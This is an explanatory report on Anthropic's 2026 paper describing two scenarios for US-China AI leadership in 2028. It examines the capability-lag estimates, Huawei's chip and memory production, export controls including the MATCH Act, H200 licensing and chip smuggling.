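# Anthropic's Two Scenarios for AI Leadership in 2028

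## The paper and the two worlds it describes

*2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* is a policy paper on the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released it on 14 May 2026. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic argues that the actions of policymakers in Washington in 2026 will determine which scenario occurs. It asks them to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking machines, act against the copying of American models, and support exports of American AI.

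The paper appeared while President Trump was visiting China to meet Xi Jinping, as ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) reported. Congress was also debating chip licenses and access to cloud computing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing no coincidence. Anthropic had taken the same position earlier. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in a critique in his newsletter, ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025.

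Anthropic calls both scenarios "hypothetical" and uses them to illustrate how present policy could shape 2028. It gives no probability for either and describes no third scenario, so the paper is closer to a case for three policies than to a forecast. Anthropic also has a financial interest in those policies because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones. Two of the policies would hold back its competitors, and the third would help it sell abroad. That interest makes outside evidence on each step of the argument more valuable. Everything else in the paper depends on the premise that "transformative AI", which Anthropic equates with a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028.

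### Terms

*Compute* is the computing power that AI models need, in practice large numbers of advanced chips. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Generating answers for customers, which the industry calls inference, also takes computing power. Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI capability to the use of more compute, and it relies on "scaling laws", the pattern that performance improves predictably as computing power and data grow. It also considers talent, data and better algorithms important, but of no use without enough chips.

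A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. The *capability lead* is how long it takes one country to match the other's best model. If an American company releases a model in January and the first Chinese model to equal it comes out in August, the lead is seven months.

*Export controls* are the US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They can have an effect because a few companies in friendly countries dominate the supply. Nvidia in the US designs the best-known AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. When the paper came out, the controls covered chip sales but not *remote access*, which means using a chip in a foreign data center over a network.

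*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic calls it a "distillation attack" when a Chinese company opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with an American company and collects its model's answers in bulk.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Claude is closed, so customers send their requests to servers Anthropic controls, and Anthropic can refuse a request or shut down an account. Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards, and a foreign business can run it in its own data center without buying anything from an American provider. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

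### The four fronts

Anthropic objects to the word "race", on the ground that there is no finish line after which one side has won for good (though it goes on using the word). It prefers to speak of a lasting contest on four fronts:

1. Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
2. Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
3. Global distribution: whose chips and models the world economy runs on.
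4. Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic transition.

The paper ranks intelligence first for two reasons. It predicts that the capabilities of the best models will drive the largest geopolitical changes, and it describes capability as a main cause of success on the second and third fronts, because buyers at home and abroad want the better model. All of this depends on compute, since a country short of chips can neither train the best models nor serve them to many users.

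But Anthropic then qualifies the ranking by saying that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead if it adopted them faster in its economy and security services and sold them cheaply around the world. Scenario two depends on that qualification, because in it China never takes the lead in intelligence. The means Anthropic has in mind is Beijing's "AI+" (or "AI Plus") initiative, which Brookings, the Washington think tank, describes as a program to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and government services.

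Anthropic writes two sentences about resilience, then says it will not focus on the subject. This omission weakens the scenarios. Scenario one includes "unprecedented economic growth" from powerful AI, which could put many people out of work. On its policy page, Anthropic treats labor market disruption as serious enough for its own policy framework. Yet in the paper, the American lead grows for two years without layoffs or political backlash slowing it, and China's rulers face no such trouble either.

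### The two scenarios side by side

The table gives what Anthropic writes in the two scenarios themselves. "Empty" marks a subject on which a scenario has nothing.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The US advantage is widening. Chinese chipmakers remain years behind, and well-funded enforcement frustrates smuggling and remote access. | China's own chip production is weak. It makes up the shortage with American chips that it buys under license, smuggles in or uses remotely. |
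| Capability lead | 12 to 24 months and growing. China gets the new American capabilities of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. | A few months. Chinese labs are approaching parity. |
| Adoption at home | US adoption is succeeding, with powerful AI at work in cybersecurity, finance, health care and the life sciences. Empty on adoption in China. | China adopts quickly in its economy and state and gets more out of slightly weaker models. Empty on adoption in the US. |
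| World markets | American AI is the "backbone of the global economy". Chinese firms compete only in a narrow group of autocracies. | Huawei and Alibaba data centers are common worldwide, above all in poorer countries, and run cheap, good-enough Chinese models. |
| Cybersecurity | Defenders use advanced AI to close off weak points and make it harder for China to get into American systems and stay there. | China's military hackers gain more access to critical infrastructure in the US and most other countries. |
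| Military power | One sentence: the American advantage deters aggression. Empty on weapons and forces. | The balance of power shifts toward China as it deploys AI in the military domain. Empty on weapons and forces, apart from hacking. |
| Science | "Scientific dynamism", and the best researchers move to where the frontier is. No particular discoveries. | Empty. |
| Who sets the rules | Democracies, in a growing coalition, with leverage over Beijing on AI governance. | Empty on global rules. China gains "significant influence" over the markets that use its infrastructure. |

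Some of these rows compare different things. On adoption, Anthropic sets American success in one scenario beside Chinese success in the other, so a reader cannot tell whether American adoption falls behind in scenario two, or by how much. In the science row, scenario one includes scientific gains, but nothing in scenario two indicates that American science would do worse, and a US lead of a few months might bring most of the same discoveries.

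The recommendations do not quite match the scenarios either. Early in the paper, Anthropic lists faster adoption of AI in democracies as one of three conditions for reaching scenario one. In the final list, it replaces that condition with exports of American AI, and none of the three measures concerns adoption inside the United States. Yet in scenario two, China's advantage comes largely from faster adoption at home. Anthropic does write on its policy page that democratic governments will have to broaden their use of AI significantly to stay ahead.

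### What scenario two describes, and what the introduction warns of

The short introduction above the paper gives a darker version of the second scenario than the paper itself does. In the introduction, Chinese firms end up "catching up to the frontier and even overtaking America", authoritarian regimes shape the rules and norms of AI, and "the best models enable automated repression at scale". Anthropic calls the result an authoritarian triumph. In the paper's scenario, under a heading that describes the two sides as "neck-and-neck", Chinese models are "only a few months behind" and "slightly less capable", so the best models are still American.

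The introduction seems to overstate the scenario when it summarizes it. The two passages would agree if "overtaking" meant overall power, including adoption and exports, but the sentence is hard to read that way because it has Chinese firms first catching up to the frontier, which is a matter of model capability. The discrepancy has had some effect on how people understood the paper. ThePrint quoted the introduction's version, with its authoritarian rules and automated repression, as the content of the second scenario, while The Decoder reported the near-parity that the scenario actually describes.

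One of Anthropic's main examples has the same ambiguity. In April 2026 it gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model before an American one, the Chinese Communist Party would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure. That is a danger of being overtaken. In scenario two, an American lab would still build such a model first and would have some months to repair its own side's software before a Chinese lab caught up. Those months may be too few, but that is a separate argument that needs different evidence.

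### Scenario two and the present

Anthropic estimates that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months" and adds that such estimates are uncertain. On capability, scenario two is therefore close to the present situation lasting two more years.

Outside measurements mostly agree. Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into a single index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Shortly before the paper came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model so far, and placed it about eight months behind. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted that result with an independent index that showed a roughly constant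 gap. CAISI later tested another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and found that its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, called the performance gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. This conflicts with the other figures less than it seems to, because the 2.7% is a difference in scores, while Epoch AI and CAISI measure a delay. A model can score a few points below the leader and still be half a year behind. Anthropic's scenarios are about delay, so the estimates in months are the relevant ones.

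Those estimates have moved in both directions since May. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that by July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at three to six months and said it might grow to nine, because Washington had tightened its rules on remote access and American companies had made distillation harder. Nine months would still fall short of scenario one. In Epoch AI's record since 2023, the lead at its widest has reached only the lower end of Anthropic's 12 to 24 months.

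Scenario one departs from the trend, while scenario two needs an explanation of why a familiar gap would do so much more harm in 2028 than it does now. The paper offers two. China might adopt and export AI much faster than it does today, or the models on both sides might be so much more powerful that even the second-best is dangerous in the hands of a hostile state. The second explanation depends on the premise of transformative AI, while the first could hold without it.

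In May 2026 Anthropic valued the American lead as time in which democracies could write the rules. In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He argues that the lead now also limits how far American companies can slow down, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. He still wants the chip controls, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he expects such measures to widen the lead over the next three to five years, a period that runs past the paper's horizon of 2028.

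How large a lead would be enough is an open question in both scenarios. Zilan Qian, a scholar of Chinese AI policy at the research organization GovAI, put the question to people in Washington who wanted stricter controls. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none had a clear answer, and that their implicit answer seemed to be that a larger lead is always better. Anthropic's paper gives a figure but does not explain why 12 months would be enough when eight are not.

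### From chips to consequences

The argument that connects the three policies to the two worlds has four links.

Anthropic argues that China cannot make enough good chips, so its labs depend on American chips that they buy, smuggle or use remotely. It also argues that Chinese labs copy American models through distillation and use them as tools in their own research, which lets them stay closer to American labs than their chips alone would allow. Distillation itself takes a good deal of compute, so a lab with too few chips cannot make full use of the answers it has collected from American models.

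If Washington closes both channels, Anthropic expects the gap to keep widening, because a lab with more compute can run more experiments, finds better algorithms sooner, and increasingly uses its own models to help build the next ones. Anthropic is more cautious in the summary, where it "may be possible" to lock in the lead of 12 to 24 months, than in scenario one, where the lead follows from the policies.

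The last link connects the lead to its effects on security, the economy and political rules. Most of ChinAI's objections are to this link, which someone could reject while accepting the first three. Ding doubts that armies and economies can absorb a new technology nearly as fast as Anthropic assumes, and he doubts that China would do it faster than the United States. A critic of the first link would have to show that China can make up its chip shortage at home. Anthropic rules that out in both scenarios, since Chinese chip production is still weak in 2028 even in scenario two.

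## The AI chips China can make at home

Most of the evidence on whether China can make up its chip shortage at home concerns Huawei, the telecommunications group that has become the country's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei sells the chips under the name Ascend, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the processors. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to supply high-bandwidth memory.

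### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them store data and feed it to them. Both sit on an interposer, a silicon base whose dense wiring carries data between them. A company that lacks any one of these parts cannot finish the chip.

Manufacturing depends above all on lithography, which prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer layer by layer. Finer patterns need light with a shorter wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Only ASML makes them, and they cost $150 million to $400 million each. The Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light, and the better ones, called immersion machines, sharpen the image with a layer of water between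 the lens and the wafer.

SMIC has to work with DUV. To print details too fine for a single exposure, it exposes the same layer two, three or four times, a technique called multi-patterning. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, explain that a 7-nanometer chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that the dozen or so most critical layers need multi-patterning. The nanometer figure names a generation of chipmaking, and a smaller figure means denser transistors. SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips by 2022 without owning an EUV machine. But its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that twofold gap to last through 2030 because it does not expect China to have its own EUV machines before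 then.

Multi-patterning also lowers the yield, the share of dies that work. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put SMIC's yields at 7 nanometers below 50%, compared with 90% for TSMC. The American Enterprise Institute puts the yield of SMIC's 5-nanometer process as low as 20% and its cost 40 to 50% above TSMC's.

Manufacturing defects ruin a greater share of large dies than small ones. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield of a die is roughly e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone processor work, the same defect rate leaves only 12% working at 800 square millimeters, about the size of a large AI processor. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18% for the 665-square-millimeter dies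 in Huawei's Ascend 910C of 2025, and 35% for the 400-square-millimeter dies in this year's Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank its dies to improve yields, because TSMC had reportedly made many of the larger ones and the 950 relies much more on SMIC. After taking apart a Huawei phone, TechInsights reported in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) that SMIC's newest process works for a phone processor, but it expects low yields on the much larger dies that data centers need.

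HBM consists of stacked memory dies. China made little of its own and stocked up before the American ban took effect. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Chinese firms obtained 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those in the month between the announcement of the controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is only starting to replace it. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reported that the company had delayed its version of HBM3, a more recent generation, to the second half of 2026. Memory makers will eventually need EUV too. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* estimates that CXMT can keep using DUV up to the 1β generation, and that progress beyond it becomes extremely difficult.

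China is strongest at packaging, the step that joins the parts into one chip. Its assembly companies have decades of experience and can still import many of the tools they need. Huawei will depend heavily on them. It plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028, but SMIC's next process will raise transistor density by only about 20%. Most of the gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon into each package. A larger package has more ways to fail, and each failure wastes good dies and scarce memory.

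HBM currently limits output. Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC could supply millions of dies with less than half of its advanced capacity. With enough memory, they wrote, Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. They also note that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC. The American Enterprise Institute considers processor dies the most consequential bottleneck and the hardest to overcome, which may well be true over a longer period. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028 as CXMT expands, and the weakness of Huawei's processors, which stems from lithography, to matter more.

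### How much Huawei produces

Anthropic writes that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip, taken from the two companies' published roadmaps, by the number he expected the company to make. In his median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. He then doubled all three numbers to avoid accusations of underrating Huawei. For Nvidia, he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and growth of 50% a year, slower than its growth in 2025.

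The 4% and 2% figures come from the doubled case. In the median case, Huawei has less than 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027, so Anthropic quotes the figures less favorable to its argument without saying so.

The doubling was slightly less generous than McGuire believed. He described 800,000 chips in 2025 as twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already published a figure of 805,000, and Epoch AI now also puts the total at 800,000. McGuire is also a participant in the debate. The same analysis argues against selling China better chips, and Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) quotes him supporting a bill to tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. However, Epoch AI arrives at nearly the same share by starting from the supply of memory, which supports his estimate.

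Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of them, 750,000, are a version of the 950 that uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, made with foreign HBM from the stockpile and from smuggling in 2025. The remaining 320,000 are 950s with HBM, of which 240,000 use Chinese memory and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

Each 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of an Nvidia H100, so the 1.07 million chips of that type come to 0.54 million H100e. Each 910C has a little under 0.8 of an H100's performance, so 430,000 of them add 0.34 million, for a total of 0.88 million H100e. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips, mostly from its two newest generations, come to 23 million H100e.

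| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 0.88 million | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's share is therefore 3.8%, or at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The gap is probably wider in practice, because H100e measures a chip's theoretical performance and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When the Chinese lab DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

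For the following years, Epoch AI calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It arrived at about one million H100e in 2028, when Nvidia produces nearly 100 million, so Huawei stays at around 1% of Nvidia's output. Counting only Chinese HBM, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, which gives it almost 200 times as much computing power in total. In 2028 it has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a total about 100 times Huawei's. Chinese memory production grows very fast in this calculation, but Nvidia's chips improve so much in the same years that Huawei gains little.

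The 1% leaves out smuggled memory and chips without HBM, so it is closer to a lower bound than a forecast. Neither would raise it much. If Huawei made as many chips without HBM in 2028 as it does this year (750,000), they would add about 0.4 million H100e and leave Huawei below 2% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as China supplies to it in 2028. That would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI calls implausible, and would raise Huawei to roughly 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

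Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of the processor. By that measure, its 2028 output using Chinese HBM is 3.2% of Nvidia's. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model is answering users, so H100e somewhat understates how useful Ascend chips are for that work.

These figures compare only Nvidia and Huawei. Counting other makers would probably widen the gap between the countries. McGuire estimates that Google's own AI chips added about a third to Nvidia's total in 2025, while Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, would add about an eighth to Huawei's. The figures also leave out the American chips that Chinese labs use.

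### Evidence that China is doing better

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres argue that older lithography machines are letting Chinese chipmakers expand much faster than Washington expected. ASML shipped 129 of the relevant immersion machines in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of its DUV sales that year, so Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that they bought about 90 of the machines. Each can make up to 2.4 million exposures a year if it runs nonstop. They calculate that even with repeated exposures and terrible yields, those 90 machines could process several million wafers a year at the 7-nanometer level. They also conclude that China's whole fleet can almost certainly print the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants in 2026.

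This does not conflict with Epoch AI's estimate. Each 910C or 950 contains two processor dies, so 1.6 million dies make 800,000 chips, which is fewer than Epoch AI already credits to Huawei. Fedasiuk and Torres also put China's current production at 1 to 2% of that of the US and its allies. Their calculation shows that the dies would be ready if the memory were available. The five million 910Cs that Patel and colleagues thought possible without the HBM shortage would come to about four million H100e, which would still leave China far behind, at a sixth of Nvidia's 2026 output instead of 1/26.

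Market figures look even better for China. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecasts that domestic suppliers will take nearly 90% of the Chinese market for high-end AI chips this year. They held 41% of the somewhat different market for AI servers in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Before the export controls, Nvidia alone had about 90%.

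A market share can rise without any increase in production. Suppose Chinese buyers get one million domestic chips and one million American ones in one year, then one million domestic and 100,000 American ones in the next. The domestic share rises from 50% to 91%, although Chinese factories made no more chips and the country received 45% fewer. Huawei's production is growing, but part of the change in share comes from the loss of legal Nvidia sales. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a growing imbalance between demand and supply, with access to advanced processors, HBM and packaging still "severely constrained". Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad do not count as sales in China.

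Huawei's best way to compensate for its weak chips is to connect many of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and it plans to ship an 8,192-chip "SuperPoD" at the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This helps a good deal for some work. Many current models consist of numerous specialized parts, called experts, and use only a few for each word. A large system can spread the experts over many chips, and the messages between chips are small enough for Huawei's slower connections. But distant chips in a SuperPoD have to share connections that may become congested, whereas every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed. Huawei has not published measurements that show how much this reduces performance.

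Linking chips can make better use of them, but it does not increase the number Huawei can build. If each chip is worth half an H100, a full SuperPoD has about 4,100 H100e, as much as 15 Nvidia racks with this year's average chip. Even in his doubled case, McGuire calculates that Huawei could build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with nearly 300,000 Nvidia racks. A single Chinese lab might still assemble one very capable system this way, and China's cheap electricity makes the extra power use less of a problem.

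### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

A common objection to the whole policy is that it gives China the motive and the customers to build its own industry. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, so they find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. Chipmakers that cannot buy from ASML have to order from Chinese toolmakers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument in October 2026, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Dassen has an interest in the argument because ASML would lose sales, but TrendForce, which has no such stake, also writes that China has sped up its efforts despite the restrictions.

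Anthropic replies that Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the controls. The industrial plan Made in China 2025 and the national chip fund are both years older. This is correct, but the controls could still have made China try harder. Huawei's spending suggests that they did. Patel and colleagues report that the company spent almost nothing on chipmaking equipment in 2022, the year Washington introduced its broad controls, and $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the fourth-largest buyer in the world.

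Anthropic also replies that there is little evidence of these efforts threatening the American lead, and this part of its reply is stronger. SMIC tested a Chinese immersion DUV machine in September 2025, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* noted that by the following April nobody had confirmed that the leading Chinese immersion scanner was in use for production. The Substrate's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) judged that China's EUV prototypes were most likely far from working reliably. China can spend more on independence and still have fewer chips than it would have had with access to foreign memory and TSMC's factories.

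China's import restrictions also weaken the objection. TrendForce reported in August that China was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States allows Nvidia to sell there, while encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. Huawei would therefore keep much of its protected market even if the United States relaxed its rules.

Anthropic has the stronger argument for the years to 2028, but it is less clear who will be right after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is at least 12 times what it could make in 2028 using Chinese memory, but still less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output. Huawei also plans to stack processor dies in its Ascend chips from 2030, which would partly make up for the lack of EUV. Anthropic's scenarios end in 2028, but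 governments also have to weigh a wider lead now against a stronger Chinese industry in the 2030s.

### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

Anthropic identifies DUV machines and their maintenance as gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. The rules often depend on who the buyer is and what it says it will make. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Chinese companies have legally bought machines for older kinds of chips and then upgraded them. American toolmakers may not service their machines in China's advanced factories, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may.

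The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, is meant to end these differences. It would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to all of China. It also names five Chinese companies, including Huawei, SMIC and CXMT, whose factories would face a presumption of denial for a wider range of equipment. CXMT's inclusion matters because HBM is the current bottleneck, and Patel and colleagues had complained in 2025 that the company was still missing from Washington's list of restricted firms. Allied governments would have 150 days, extendable by 90, to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology.

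The allies object to the bill. Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in November that his government was working to stop it. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner insisted that allies should decide export controls jointly, but the White House told European officials that the initiative came from Congress, according to a Politico report relayed in Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that Beijing had already condemned the plan in July, when lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill.

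The MATCH Act is close to becoming law. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last committee chairman whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If the president signs this one in December, the 150 days will end in May 2027, and an extension could last until August.

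That leaves little time to affect the chips China makes in 2028, especially as several hundred DUV machines are already there. A ban on sales doesn't affect those machines, but a ban on servicing could, because they need specialized maintenance about every six months and ASML often does the work on site. But Congress has softened the servicing provision. Eastland reports that an earlier version would have forbidden ASML and other toolmakers to service restricted machines in China, whereas they will now need American permission. The effect will depend on how often Washington grants it.

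## American chips that reach China: sales, smuggling and rented data centers

Chips from Chinese designers provide about a third of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. The rest comes from American chips, which those companies have bought legally, smuggled into the country or rented in data centers abroad. These three channels narrow in scenario one and stay open in scenario two.

The most complete public count of China's compute is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria published in April 2026. Zakaria added up the chips from every source and converted them to H100 equivalents (H100e).

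| Source of compute | H100e | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 0.46 million | 0.40 to 0.57 million | 16% |
| American chips smuggled in | 0.45 million | 0.19 to 1.35 million | 16% |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 0.90 million | 0.56 to 1.10 million | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.60 to 1.80 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

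Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, separately estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve their users, and he too arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk is still confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude. The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips rest largely on company reports, but those for smuggled and rented chips, which matter most to Anthropic's argument, are much less certain.

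### Licensed sales

The US government repeatedly tightened its export limits after Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within them. The controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals. After the Commerce Department stopped those sales a year later, Nvidia developed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but very fast memory. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the government restricted them too, in April 2025. H20s account for almost half of China's legally sold computing power when measured in H100e. This measure understates their value, because an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running a finished model for users.

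In December 2025 President Trump reopened chip sales to China by announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 there. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and nearly seven times as fast as an H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and capped exports at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. In *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated from past sales that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. It put the computing power of a million H200s at about four times what China could manufacture in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output this year is much higher, at 0.88 million H100e, but even on that figure a million H200s would add more to China's supply than Huawei would.

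Applicants must also certify that a sale will not reduce the supply to American customers. The Institute for Progress doubts that newly made H200s could meet this condition, because they take memory and factory capacity from better chips that American companies are waiting for. It calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, in which case the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained.

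Chinese companies badly wanted the chips, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the license records on 19 November in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s or comparable AMD MI325X chips, and Commerce approved 879,000. Almost a third of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

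Very few of the chips reached China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none had shipped by May. In July a Commerce official told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. Eastland reports that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October.

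Beijing seems to have caused most of the shortfall. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Chinese import approval. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month that approval had come, but the import restrictions that TrendForce described were still in place in August. Scenario two includes a loosening of American controls on chip sales, which took place in January but has so far brought China hardly any chips. But Beijing could reverse its policy much faster than Huawei could build factories, and a million H200s would raise China's total compute by about a third.

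### Smuggling

Smugglers need a company outside China that can buy the chips without arousing suspicion. In the largest alleged scheme, people at Supermicro, an American server maker, sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which passed them to brokers who shipped them to China. Anthropic says that $2.5 billion in servers was diverted to China in this case. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), prosecutors specify in the indictment only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May of 2025, although they also allege that most of the servers ended up there.

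The second-largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centers. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are.

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations that together allege about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI reduced the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that authorities and journalists find 25% of the trade, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The resulting export-side estimate has a median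 of 530,000 H100e.

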